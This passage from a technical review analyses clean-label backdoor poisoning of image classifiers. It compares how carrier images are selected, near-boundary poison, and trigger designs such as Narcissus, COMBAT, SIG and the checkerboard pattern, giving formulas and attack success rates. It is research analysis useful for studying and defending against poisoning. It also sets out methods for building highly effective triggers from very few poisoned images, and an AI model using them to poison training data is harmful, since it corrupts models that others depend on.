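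The gains were much smaller on GTSRB, the German road-sign dataset. With 5% of the target class poisoned, selection by self-supervised features raised the patch's success rate from 5.7% to 10.4% and the stripes' from 47.6% to 54.9%. Some versions of the method did worse than random selection. On a VGG-19, for example, one surrogate trained with unrelated photographs lowered the blended picture's success rate from 24.9% to 16.6%. The researchers nevertheless describe the improvement on this dataset as consistent. The weaker results may be because road signs look very different from the photographs used to train the pretrained networks and surrogates.

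The most direct evidence that the choice of images matters comes from a test with Narcissus, an attack whose trigger the attacker optimises in advance. The VinUniversity researchers put its trigger on 25 CIFAR-10 images. The attack succeeded 13.1% of the time when those images were easy, 56.2% when they were chosen at random and 89.7% when they were hard.

Seeing the other classes gave no clear advantage. With 500 poisoned images, Gao and colleagues' loss method, which uses all ten classes, achieved 87.6% with the patch, 58.2% with the blended picture and 80.8% with the stripes. Selection by self-supervised features achieved 91.7%, 52.9% and 80.6%. (The comparison printed in *Wicked Oddities* gives 66.5% for the blended picture, but elsewhere the paper lists that figure as the result for 1,000 poisoned images.)

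### Hard, unusual or near a boundary

The nearest-neighbour score measures how unusual an image is, although the researchers call the images they select with it "hard". A small example shows the difference between unusual and hard images. Suppose a network describes each image by two features, and its score for "bird" over "frog" is the first feature. Typical birds are at (3, 0), typical frogs are at (−3, 0), and the boundary is where the first feature is zero. The last column shows how much a trigger must add for the score to reach 1.

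| Image labelled "bird" | Features | Distance from typical bird | Distance from boundary | Probability of "bird" | Trigger must add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | (3, 0) | 0 | 3 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Odd, but nothing like a frog | (3, 8) | 8 | 3 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Halfway to a frog | (0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Looks just like a frog | (−3, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0.05 | 4 |

An attacker who chose the most unusual bird would get one that the model already classifies confidently, so the trigger wouldn't help the model classify it. Choosing the bird with the highest loss would select the one that looks just like a frog. Only the bird that looks halfway between a bird and a frog is near the boundary.

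In real data, these properties are only partly related. The VinUniversity researchers found a correlation of 0.504 between nearest-neighbour distance and EL2N among the CIFAR-10 images of one class, so each accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. They also found that higher scores on either measure went with stronger attacks when they used the stripe trigger.

Unusual images might help the attack because they share few features with the rest of their class, or because the most unusual images may also be hard or lie near other classes. The experiments do not distinguish these explanations. Doing so would require groups of images that match on one property and differ on another, such as equally hard birds at different distances from the nearest frogs.

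### Near-boundary images as camouflage

An attacker may also choose near-boundary images to hide the poison. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, He, Xing and colleagues (2023) observe that some defences look for training images whose features are far from the rest of their labelled class. A frog relabelled "bird" stands out less to these defences if it already resembles a bird.

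The method selects images for which a surrogate model gives the true class and the target class similar probabilities, usually within 0.2 of each other. If the target class is bird, a frog image with probabilities of 0.5 for frog and 0.4 for bird would qualify. This is only a rough test of nearness to the boundary between the two classes, because a frog image that the surrogate confidently classifies as a cat would also qualify, with probabilities near zero for both frog and bird.

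He and colleagues also analysed the cost of this choice in a simple model with two classes, each filling a disc of radius r in a two-dimensional feature space. The attacker adds a trigger to one frog and relabels it "bird". The victim trains a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both classes. If the poisoned frog ends up at distance D from the centre of the frogs, the boundary moves to a distance of (D + r)/2 from that centre. A trigger of strength α that points straight at the birds moves the centre of the frogs to

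α − (D + r)/2

beyond the boundary, and the attack success rate rises with this quantity.

With r = 1, α = 2.5 and a bird class centred 10 units away, poisoning a frog from the middle of its disc gives D = 2.5, and 93% of triggered frogs cross the boundary. Poisoning a frog from the edge nearest the birds gives D = 3.5, and only 66% cross. Poisoning one from the opposite edge gives D = 1.5, and all cross. As in the two-point argument, the backdoor is strongest when the poison lies closest to clean images with the other label.

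The experiments showed the same trade-off. He et al. poisoned 0.2% of CIFAR-10, about 100 images, and compared near-boundary images with randomly chosen ones. They also tested several defences, including Spectral Signatures, which removes outliers in feature space.

| Trigger and defence | Random images | Near-boundary images |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, no defence | 99.9% | 93.6% |
| Patch, Spectral Signatures | 0.5% | 20.2% |
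| Blended picture, no defence | 89.7% | 86.5% |
| Blended picture, Spectral Signatures | 43.7% | 55.7% |

Tightening the limit from 0.2 to 0.1 made the attack less successful both with and without defences, so getting as close as possible to the boundary was not best even for hiding the attack.

These results are compatible with the finding that hard birds make better poison, because the two attacks start from opposite sides of the boundary. In a dirty-label attack, a frog near the boundary already looks somewhat like a bird, so relabelling it as a bird creates less conflict between its label and its features than relabelling a typical frog would. In a clean-label attack, the bird keeps its correct label, but a bird near the boundary looks somewhat like a frog, so its features conflict with that label more than a typical bird's do.

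Near-boundary selection also weakened the two normally clean-label attacks that He and colleagues tested. Without defences, the label-consistent attack fell from 90.3% to 87.2% and Hidden Trigger from 81.9% to 76.3%. However, the researchers write that they took the poisoned images from the source class, whereas both attacks normally poison images of the target class. It is therefore unclear whether these results apply to correctly labelled birds near the boundary.

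### A band between two class centres

*The Eminence in Shadow* makes the strongest case for near-boundary poison. In it, Feng, Chen and colleagues at Zhejiang University and elsewhere argue that a few examples near a boundary can move it a long way. For two classes with average features μ₁ and μ₂, they define an "ambiguous" band of features z:

|(z − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2) · (μ₁ − μ₂)| ≤ δ.

The expression inside the absolute value is half the difference between z's squared distances to the two centres, so the band contains features about equally far from both. The band is a flat slab of thickness 2δ/‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ that extends infinitely in every other direction, so an image can fall in it and resemble neither class. The band also may not match the network's actual decision boundary, which depends on the last layer's weights.

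To explain why these images matter, Feng and colleagues use influence functions, which estimate how a model's weights θ would change if someone added examples to its training set:

Δθ ≈ −(η/N) H⁻¹ Σ ∇loss.

N is the size of the training set, η reflects the size of the training steps, and H describes the curvature of the loss on clean data. The sum runs over the gradients of the poisoned examples. A relabelled example in the band reportedly changes the weights about ten times as much as an example deep inside a class.

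Whether this is plausible depends on the labels. A relabelled frog deep among the frogs starts with a larger error than one on the boundary, because it fits its new label worse. With correct labels the order reverses, because a borderline bird fits its label worse than a typical one. The features and the curvature H also affect the result, but the formula doesn't imply that relabelled examples in the band generally have more influence.

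### Testing the absorption bound

Feng and colleagues then derive what they call an absorption bound. It says that as the number k of poisoned examples grows, the chance that an image in the band escapes the target class falls exponentially. In the proof, each poisoned example changes the target class's lead over the other class by an amount that averages m and never exceeds b in size. The probability of failure is then at most

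exp(−km² / 8b²),

provided that km/2 is greater than δ. They also show that the loss of clean accuracy is at most proportional to the poisoned share of the training set.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that m is positive, meaning that each poisoned example helps the attack on average, which is much of what the theory should establish. It also assumes that the examples' effects are independent, although they all carry the same trigger and the network learns from them together. Finally, it assumes that the loss is strongly convex, with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which is not true of deep networks. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the convexity assumption is strong.

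The bound is also too loose to explain the attack's efficiency. Even if every example has the largest possible effect, so that m = b, the bound requires 24 examples to guarantee 95% success. If m is a tenth of b, it requires about 2,400. Feng and colleagues report that five to ten were enough in practice.

The condition that km/2 must exceed δ limits which images the attack can affect. Under the influence formula, each example's effect is inversely proportional to the size of the training set, so a few examples in a large dataset can shift the decision boundary across only a very thin band. Ordinary frogs lie outside that band, so the attack works on them only if the trigger moves them into it.

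### Location or trigger

Eminence, the attack built on this theory, blends the same faint pattern into each image. The attacker optimises the pattern on a surrogate to make the features of all triggered images as similar as possible, whatever their class. Feng and colleagues poisoned 0.01% of the training set, or five images on CIFAR-10. In the clean-label version, the attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on three standard image networks, including when the surrogate and its data differed from the victim's. The next best attack they tested at this rate, Narcissus, succeeded 39.1% of the time. Clean accuracy changed little on CIFAR-10 but fell by up to 5.7 points in the clean-label tests on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of photographs.

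The theory concerns boundary examples that the attacker relabels, but the clean-label attack changes no labels. The most natural reading is that it gives a label to a region of feature space. Suppose the trigger gives birds and frogs nearly the same features. The network then trains on a few triggered birds, correctly labelled "bird", in a region with hardly any clean images. Once it learns to classify that region as "bird", it also classifies triggered frogs as birds. On this reading, the carrier images did not have to be near a boundary before the attacker added the trigger.

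This explanation depends on the triggered images being close together, so it would work in many places besides a boundary. The attacker's objective contains only the distances between triggered images, so a tight cluster in the middle of one class would satisfy it just as well as one near a boundary. Feng and colleagues argue that optimising on images from all classes pushes the cluster into the space between the classes. But their formal result that the cluster lands in the band assumes that its centre is already balanced between the classes.

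Feng and colleagues' experiments do not settle the matter, because they varied the trigger's strength and the amount of surrogate data but never the location of the poison. A fair test would compare equally tight clusters of poison in the band, inside another class and far from every class. Another would put an ordinary patch on images that are already in the band. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) argues instead that triggered images work best where clean data are rare. Clean data are often rare between two classes, but they are also rare far from all classes.

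### Choosing images and triggers together

Wu and colleagues changed the images and the trigger separately as well as together, so their results show what each contributes. They improved the selection by considering which wrong classes a network confuses an image with, as well as how often it forgets the image. Let F(x, c) be the number of times the network forgets image x by switching to wrong class c. One version of their score is

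score(x) = Σ w(c) · F(x, c),

where the weight w(c) is smaller for classes that the target class is often confused with. Suppose a network forgets airplanes 900 times by calling them birds, 90 times by calling them ships and 9 times by calling them frogs. If these are the only errors, the weights are 0.50 for birds, 0.67 for ships and 0.83 for frogs. An airplane that the network mistakes for a frog therefore counts for more than one that it mistakes for a bird.

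In the earlier comparison with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, choosing images with the best version of this score instead of forgetting events raised the patch's success rate from 71.7% to 82.1% and the blended picture's from 71.1% to 84.9%. One possible reason is that the trigger has to work on every other class. If all the poisoned airplanes look somewhat like birds, the network learns to weight the trigger above bird features, but it may not learn to weight it above frog features. These gains are some evidence that resemblance to other classes matters beyond difficulty, although the new score may simply measure difficulty better.

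Wu and colleagues also selected images for concealment, for instance by putting a black patch on images that are already dark in that spot. Finally, they redesigned the triggers' colours. People notice changes in blue less than changes in green, so for the blended picture they raised the share of the trigger in the blue channel from 20% to 30% and cut it in the green channel to 10%. With 500 poisoned images, the results were:

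| Change | Patch | Blended picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 53.4% |
| Harder images | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| Better-concealed images | 21.3% | 57.9% |
| New trigger colours | 38.7% | 60.5% |
| Harder images and new colours | 86.2% | 84.1% |
| All three | 77.7% | 77.5% |

For both triggers, choosing harder images helped more than changing the colours, and doing both worked better than either alone. Adding concealment as a selection criterion lowered scores by seven to eight points, because the images that hide a trigger best are not always the hardest. Small differences in this table may not be meaningful, since the patch on random images scored 20.5% here and 37.2% in the researchers' other comparison at the same poisoning rate.

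When a trigger is already very effective, good selection can reduce the number of poisoned images needed to very few. Wu and colleagues used their improved score to choose two of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, poisoned them with the Narcissus trigger, and reached an attack success rate of 96.1% with a clean accuracy of 95.1%.

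## Triggers that are learned without hard images

Altering or selecting the carrier images makes their natural features less useful to the network. An attacker can instead leave the carriers alone and make the trigger easier to learn. If the network learns the trigger more easily than wings and beaks, it may learn the trigger even from ordinary bird photographs chosen at random. The poisoned images would then not have to be hard to classify or close to images with other labels.

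### A fixed pattern across the whole image

An early attack of this kind came from Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*. The attack, usually called SIG, adds a faint, fixed signal to some images of the target class and changes nothing else. For road signs, the signal is a set of vertical stripes that changes each pixel in column j by

Δ sin(2πjf/m),

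where m is the width of the image, f is the number of stripes and Δ is their strength. The researchers used six stripes on images 32 pixels wide, with a strength of 20 on the 0-to-255 scale. For handwritten digits they used a ramp, which brightens the image gradually from left to right by up to 30.

They chose a signal to suit the images. The digits have a nearly uniform dark background, so a network can easily detect a ramp that a person would miss. On road signs, the natural textures made the ramp too hard to detect.

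SIG needs a lot of poison. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, and Barni and colleagues poisoned between 20% and 40% of the images of the target digit. The attack success rates were:

| Target digit | 20% poisoned | 30% poisoned | 40% poisoned | 40% poisoned, signal twice as strong in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 71% | 85% | 96% |
| 4 | 23% | 67% | 69% | 88% |
| 7 | 28% | 49% | 70% | 86% |
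| 9 | 67% | 73% | 91% | 99% |

Success dropped quickly when less than 20% of the target class was poisoned. On road signs, with 20% poisoned, success rates for four target signs ranged from 26% to 73% at the weakest test signal and from 78% to 93% at the strongest. These figures overstate the attack's overall success because they average only the seven source classes on which it worked best.

Poisoning nearly all of the target class would make the network depend on the signal to recognize that class. Barni and colleagues point out that the signal should be sufficient, but not necessary, for the network to predict the target class.

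### A pattern that already points to the target class

*NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) argues that earlier attacks needed so much poisoned data because their triggers were unrelated to the target class. Its attack searches for a pattern that networks already tend to associate with that class. This method suits an attacker who supplies images of one class and has never seen the rest of the training set.

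The attacker begins with a surrogate model trained on public images of the same general kind as the victim's. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used Tiny-ImageNet, leaving no overlap between its classes and the victim's. They then trained the surrogate briefly on the target class, so that it also learned to recognise birds. Finally, they searched for a single pattern δ that minimises

the sum of L(f(x + δ), "bird") over the bird photographs x,

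with no pixel value changing by more than 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Here f is the surrogate and L is the loss. A lower loss means that the surrogate is more confident that it sees a bird, so the pattern makes bird photographs look even more like birds to the surrogate. The attacker adds the pattern to a few randomly chosen birds before training, and adds a version three times as strong to other images afterwards.

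The label-consistent attack, by contrast, alters bird photographs to raise the surrogate's loss. Adding the Narcissus pattern to a bird photograph should make it easier to classify, which shrinks the factor 1 − p in its gradient. If a trigger could succeed only where natural features had failed, Narcissus should be weak.

Yet it needed very few images:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of the training set | Attack success rate |
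|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 97.4% |
| PubFig (faces of 83 celebrities) | 3 | 0.024% | 99.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 50 | 0.05% | 85.8% |

With the same 25 CIFAR-10 images, the label-consistent attack had a success rate of 3.2%, and even a dirty-label patch reached only 88.1%. Clean-label attacks with a plain patch or a blended picture passed 90% only when Zeng and colleagues poisoned about 70% of the target class. By then, accuracy on clean images of that class had fallen from 94% to about 85%.

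Zeng and colleagues explain that the pattern points towards the inside of the target class. This direction depends mainly on what the class's own images have in common, and much less on where a particular network's boundaries with other classes lie. Networks trained on birds should therefore tend to respond to the pattern, whatever their design. Across nine pairings of surrogate and victim networks, the attack's success rate ranged from 82% to 100%. It was 85.9% when the surrogate was trained only on public images, with no birds from the target class.

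The pattern resembles the positive triggers that Huang and colleagues describe, so the attack depends less on the poisoned examples. But the pattern cannot account for all of the attack's success if the 0.44% success rate that Zeng and colleagues report for a clean CIFAR-10 model refers to the same trigger.

### Training the trigger and the surrogate together

Narcissus optimises its trigger on a surrogate trained without poisoned images. In *COMBAT* (2024), Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues use a surrogate that trains on poisoned data, as the victim's model would. A second network, the generator, produces a faint pattern for each image. The surrogate trains on a dataset that includes correctly labelled images with the current triggers, and then the generator changes its patterns to make the surrogate assign more triggered images to the target class. Repeating these two steps produces a generator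 suited to a poisoned model.

With this objective, the generator can produce adversarial noise that fools any model, poisoned or not. In one test on CIFAR-10, the trigger sent 94.7% of images to the target class in a poisoned model and 91.3% in a model trained on clean data, so the poison contributed almost nothing. Huynh and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty whenever a separate clean model misclassified a triggered image. The rate then fell to 6.6% in the clean model and rose to 97.7% in the poisoned one, so training on the poison accounts for about 91 percentage points of the attack's success.

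The penalty also discourages conflict between images and their labels. It applies to images of every class, including the target class, so it encourages triggers that still let a clean model classify a bird as a bird. The carriers are random images of the target class, and the method does not deliberately make them harder or move them towards frogs.

Huynh and colleagues achieved these results by poisoning 2,500 images, half of the target class, with a trigger limit of 10/255. They also compared their attack with others, including a test with only 25 poisoned images:

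| Attack on CIFAR-10 | 2,500 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|
| SIG | 69.4% | 0.3% |
| Narcissus, without a stronger trigger in use | 89.1% | 47.9% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 72.3% |

The trigger limit for Narcissus and COMBAT was 10/255 in the first test and 16/255 in the second, while SIG's was 25/255 in both. The Narcissus result with 25 images is about half of the 97.4% that Zeng and colleagues achieved with the same number, which suggests that much of their attack's success came from the stronger trigger they used after training.

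COMBAT's triggers also generally worked on networks unlike the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, they succeeded at least 87% of the time on three other architectures. The exception was a small vision transformer trained on about 13,000 photographs in ten classes, on which they succeeded only 23% of the time.

### Adding gradient alignment to a universal perturbation

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that makes a clean model misclassify many different images. In *Silent Killer*, Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023) used one as a clean-label trigger. They optimised the pattern to make a surrogate model classify images of one source class as the target class, then added it to correctly labelled images of the target class.

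The attack often worked, but its success rate varied widely between digit pairs. On MNIST, the rate averaged 78.7% over all 90 pairs of source and target digits but was only 24.7% for turning a 3 into a 1. Lederer and colleagues suspect that in such cases the target digit's natural features are easy to learn, so the network relies on them more than on the trigger.

Their remedy was to alter each poisoned image further by gradient matching, as in *Sleeper Agent*. This brought the poison closer in effect to a dirty-label attack. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the average success rates were:

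| Network and dataset | Universal pattern alone | With gradient matching |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 78.7% | 97.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 90.7% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 98.5% |

The limit on each change was 16/255 for CIFAR-10 and 64/255 for MNIST. Optimising the trigger produced larger gains in a separate test with gradient matching and an 8 × 8 patch. Replacing an arbitrary patch with an optimised one raised the attack success rate from 57.4% to 95.9% on a ResNet-18 and from 25.3% to 97.4% on a VGG11.

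*Silent Killer* is weaker evidence than COMBAT that networks can learn a trigger from ordinary images. Its trigger is a universal pattern designed to fool even a clean model, so some of the attack's success does not depend on poisoning. Lederer and colleagues also chose images with large gradients to carry the trigger instead of picking them at random.

### Three conditions that guarantee success

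A model can learn to label a triggered bird "bird" without also labelling a triggered frog "bird". *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, by Lijia Yu and colleagues, proves that a model that fits clean-label poison will usually respond to the trigger on other images too if the trigger meets three conditions.

Let v(x) be the pattern the attacker adds to image x, which may differ between images. Let q₀ be the probability a clean model gives the target class, and q the probability the poisoned model gives it.

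**Adversarial noise.** A clean model no longer recognises triggered images of the target class:

average of q₀(x + v(x)) over the target class ≤ c.

**Similarity.** The patterns on other classes resemble those on the target class. For any set A of patterns,

Pr(v(x) in A, given another class) ≤ κ · Pr(v(x) in A, given the target class).

If every image has the same pattern, κ is 1, its smallest possible value.

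**Shortcut.** Poisoning changes the model's response to the pattern alone about as much as it changes the response to an image with the pattern:

average of |[q(v(x)) − q₀(v(x))] − [q(x + v(x)) − q₀(x + v(x))]| ≤ d.

Yu and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, this holds if the pattern makes poisoned images separable from clean ones by a flat boundary.

The share of triggered images that escape the target class is then, with high probability, at most

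κ · O( (R + M)/ρ + c + d + (κ − 1)/κ + s ).

Here R is the poisoned model's average loss on its training set, ρ is the poisoned share of the target class, and M measures how flexible the network is. The term s is a sampling error that shrinks as the training set grows, and the O notation omits constant factors.

Suppose, for example, that a clean model gives triggered birds a 0.1 probability of being birds, and training on the poison raises it by 0.85, to 0.95. By the shortcut condition, the model's response to the pattern alone also rises by about 0.85. By the similarity condition, so does its response to the patterns that the attacker puts on frogs. By the shortcut condition again, a triggered frog's bird probability rises by about 0.85, so the model calls it a bird. If the clean model had already given triggered birds a probability of 0.95, poisoning would have added nothing, and it would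 not follow that the model calls triggered frogs birds.

The adversarial condition therefore reintroduces the conflict between a bird's features and its label. The theorem combines the two explanations, since it requires a carrier that a clean model misclassifies and a trigger that is easy to detect. These conditions are sufficient for success, but not every attack must meet them. COMBAT still works even though its penalty discourages the adversarial condition.

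To meet all three conditions, Yu and colleagues put adversarial noise on most of the image and a shortcut pattern in the upper left corner. They compared this with other triggers on CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the training set with changes of up to 16/255:

| Trigger | Clean model's loss on triggered images | Loss when telling triggered from clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.40 | 0.014 | 12% |
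| One universal adversarial pattern | 2.92 | 0.002 | 51% |
| Adversarial noise for each image | 8.92 | 1.27 | 22% |
| Shortcut pattern | 1.19 | 0.0001 | 30% |
| Adversarial noise and shortcut | 6.53 | 0.001 | 93% |

A model without a backdoor would score about 10%, because these rates include images already in the target class. Adversarial noise and the shortcut each did poorly alone but very well together. The noise conflicts strongly with the labels, but it differs so much between images that the network cannot easily learn it as a trigger. The shortcut is very easy to detect but creates little conflict with the labels.

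These results suggest that conflict can strengthen a trigger that is already easy to learn. However, the attacker also adds the whole trigger to test images, and on an image of a frog the adversarial part weakens the frog features. This leaves less evidence against the attacker's label, so the attack could succeed more often even if conflict during training made no difference. Using the adversarial part only in training would show which explanation is right.

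### Patterns that natural images rarely contain

If a trigger does not need hard carriers, attackers have to know which patterns are easy to learn. One option is a pattern along which clean images vary little, because it stands out more from natural variation. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) covers the extreme case, a direction in which clean data have zero mean and zero variance, such as a pixel that is always dark. It proves that a single poisoned example along that direction plants a backdoor in a linear classifier if the example's strength exceeds 1/√C, where C is the regularisation parameter. The poisoned example in this proof contains only the trigger, so the result does not explain how a trigger competes with the natural features in an image of a bird.

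Yang and colleagues turned the same idea into a method for designing triggers. They measure how well the best weighted sum of pixels could separate clean images from the same images with a trigger. Adding a pattern δ at strength α moves the average of the sum w·x by α(w·δ) and leaves its spread unchanged. The separability is the squared shift divided by the combined variance of the two groups:

α²(w·δ)² / (2wᵀΣw),

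where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each pixel varies and how pixels vary together. With the best choice of weights, this becomes

(α²/2) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

If two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, they tend to be bright or dark together, so their sum varies much more between images than their difference does.

| Pattern δ | Effect | Variance of that quantity in clean images | δᵀΣ⁻¹δ |
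|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Raises the sum by 2 | 3.8 | 2²/3.8 ≈ 1.05 |
| (1, −1) | Raises the difference by 2 | 0.2 | 2²/0.2 = 20 |

Both patterns change each pixel by the same amount, but the pattern that brightens one pixel and darkens the other is 19 times as separable as the one that brightens both.

Not every analysis favours low-variance directions. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) concludes that, for a model that behaves linearly, a trigger is easier to implant along a direction of large variance because it is already large in "whitened" units. But whitening normally divides each direction by its standard deviation, which favours the low-variance pattern. In the two-pixel example, the low-variance pattern (1, −1) then has a length of about 4.5, compared with about 1.0 for (1, 1). The analyses may therefore disagree because they measure the trigger's size differently.

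### The checkerboard

An attacker who has not seen the training data does not know Σ. Yang and colleagues replace it with a general assumption about photographs, that neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. They also require the pattern to change red, green and blue equally. If gᵢ is the change at pixel i, on a scale from −1 to 1, the attacker then maximises

a · (sum of (gᵢ − gⱼ)² over neighbouring pixels) + b · (sum of gᵢ² over all pixels),

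where a and b are any positive numbers and each pixel's neighbours are those above, below, left and right. The first part rewards contrast between neighbours, which the assumption treats as rare in natural images.

No squared difference can exceed 4, and no squared change can exceed 1. A checkerboard of single pixels reaches both limits everywhere at once:

g = +1 where the row and column numbers add up to an even number, and −1 elsewhere.

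Its negative is the only other pattern that does so. The values of a and b change the score but not which pattern scores best, so the attacker does not have to estimate them. The trigger comes from a formula and requires no images, surrogate model or search. The attacker then adds it to randomly chosen images of the target class.

Yang and colleagues tested it on four datasets, using the same trigger strength in training and in use. The last column gives the best result among earlier attacks that had the same limit on pixel changes and the same number of poisoned images.

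| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of target class | Pixel limit | Checkerboard | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 10/255 | 95.7% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 10/255 | 96.4% | 11.4% |
| CelebA-8 (faces in eight classes) | 20 | 0.04% | 10/255 | 100% | 47.8% |
| IN-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 520 | 40% | 16/255 | 83.8% | 57.7% |

Clean accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained without poison. Clean models assigned at most 5.2% of checkerboarded images to the target class, so the trigger had almost no effect on them. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time for each of the ten target classes. With only one poisoned image, it still succeeded 74.4% of the time.

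The comparison uses amounts of poison that suit the checkerboard. For example, COMBAT achieved only 6.1% with 20 CIFAR-10 images, but 92.2% when the researchers tested it at its published settings with 500. One earlier attack, which has no pixel limit because it edits visible attributes of the pictures, did better than the checkerboard on IN-100, with 93.4%.

The differences between datasets fit the idea that a trigger works best where clean images vary little. Yang and colleagues note that the faces have smoother backgrounds than most photographs. The IN-100 pictures have rich textures with more fine contrast. On IN-100, reducing the number of poisoned images from 520 to 460 cut the attack's success rate from 83.8% to 59.2%. But the datasets also differ in image size and number of classes, so texture may not fully explain the differences in success.

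The attack's success also depends on the network. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the attack had success rates between 89% and 99% on four convolutional networks, and 50% and 36% on two vision transformers. With 100 poisoned images, the rates on the transformers rose to 76% and 54%. On IN-100, the rates were between 79% and 85% on three networks pretrained on the full ImageNet collection and then fine-tuned on the poisoned data.

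### What separability leaves out

A highly separable pattern can still fail. Yang and colleagues compared eight patterns on CIFAR-10, each with 20 poisoned images and a limit of 10/255. Two of the patterns came from measuring the covariance of all 50,000 training images and searching for the most separable pattern.

| Pattern | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.6% |
| Random black and white pixels | 4.2% |
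| Measured covariance, colours free to differ | 10.2% |
| Measured covariance, same change in every colour | 93.5% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 58.4% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 84.0% |
| Checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks | 33.9% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.7% |

The search that allowed different changes in each colour had the most freedom to increase separability, but its pattern worked only 10.2% of the time. Unusual colour combinations may be easy to detect statistically but not easy for an image network to learn. Similarly, the paper's formulas give horizontal and vertical stripes the same score on a square image, but the two patterns' success rates differ by more than 25 percentage points.

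The linear theory also cannot fully describe how a network detects the checkerboard. Flipping a 32-pixel-wide image from left to right turns the pattern into its negative, as does shifting it by one pixel. If training includes these flips and shifts, a single weighted sum's responses to the pattern and its negative would tend to cancel out. The network has to respond to the fine contrast in both versions, which it can do if it has several layers.

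A more basic difficulty is why the network uses the trigger at all. In the earlier one-unknown calculation, a dirty-label image fell short of its desired score by 2, and the trigger made up some of that shortfall. Suppose natural features already bring a poisoned bird to within 0.1 of its desired score. The slope along the trigger becomes

u = 0.1φα / (λ + s² + φα²),

where φ is the poisoned share of the training set, λ is the regularisation and s² is the variance of clean images along the trigger. The trigger's contribution to the score, αu, is always less than 0.1. A small s² lets the trigger make up more of the shortfall, but it cannot create a larger one.

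There is no sign that the network learns these triggers early in training, before natural features have reduced the shortfall, though this could explain how they are learned without hard images. If it did, poisoned images should reach a low loss sooner than clean ones. In defence tests that looked for this, Yang and colleagues found that checkerboarded images had losses similar to those of clean images or even higher. Zeng and colleagues also found that their poisoned images had about the same loss as clean ones. These triggers are easy to learn in the sense that a few examples are enough.

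Yang and colleagues separate the design of the trigger from whether a model will learn it during training, which they test by experiment. Their mathematics therefore does not explain why a single image can be so effective.

### Whether the poison needs a conflict

Narcissus, COMBAT and the checkerboard all work on randomly chosen carriers, so an attacker does not have to find hard images or alter birds to resemble frogs. A clean-label backdoor therefore does not need poison deliberately placed near other classes.

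It is harder to show that no conflict arises by accident. A checkerboard could make a bird photograph harder for a clean model to recognise, which would be consistent with the slightly higher losses on some poisoned images. The trigger's success rate in a clean model does not settle this, because it measures only how often the model labels non-bird images "bird". COMBAT provides better evidence, because it penalises its generator for triggers that make a clean model misclassify birds. Narcissus does too, because its pattern makes the surrogate more confident in the correct label.

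These results do not rule out a benefit from conflict or difficulty. The VinUniversity researchers found that the Narcissus trigger worked far better on hard carriers than on easy ones, so the choice of carrier still matters even with a good trigger. Gradient matching improved the universal pattern in *Silent Killer*, and adversarial noise improved the shortcut in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, but both changes did more than add conflict.

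Researchers could use the checkerboard to compare equally hard birds at different distances from the nearest frogs. A strength of 4/255 would suit this comparison better than full strength, which leaves little room for improvement.

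## How perturbation size affects attack success

Larger changes to images usually make a backdoor stronger, but the effect depends on which change is larger. A clean-label attacker can alter a carrier image to make it harder to classify, then add the trigger. After training, the attacker adds the trigger to other images and may use a different strength. Papers often use the same words for the size of the alteration, the strength of the trigger in training, and its strength after training.

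| Size that grows | Effect on attack success | Who might notice it | Effect on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation of the carrier | Usually rises, though very large changes can weaken the attack | People inspecting the training data | Small in most tests |
| Trigger strength in training | Rises if the trigger is equally strong in use; rises and then falls if the strength in use is fixed | People inspecting the training data | Usually rises when the poison is relabelled |
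| Trigger strength in use | Usually rises if the model has learned the trigger | People inspecting inputs to the finished model | None, because training is over |

Some attacks use only two of these sizes. The checkerboard attack does not alter its carriers, and Hidden Trigger perturbs its carriers but adds no visible trigger to them.

### Putting budgets on one scale

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 values between 0 and 255. Changing every value by d gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of d and an ℓ2 norm of d√3072, or about 55d.

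| Change to the image | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Every value by 5.4 | 5.4 | 300 |
| Every value by 8 | 8 | 443 |
| Every value by 10 | 10 | 554 |
| Every value by 16 | 16 | 887 |
| One pixel from black to white | 255 | 442 |
| A 3 × 3 patch, every value by 255 | 255 | 1,325 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 10 allows a total ℓ2 change of up to 554, more than the label-consistent attack's ℓ2 budget of 300. But the ℓ2 budget allows larger changes to individual values, such as changing every value in a 3 × 3 patch by about 58.

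The figure of 1,325 for a full-contrast patch is an upper limit, reached only if every value in the patch goes from one end of the scale to the other. On a mid-grey background, a black-and-white patch changes each value by about 128, which gives an ℓ2 norm of about 660.

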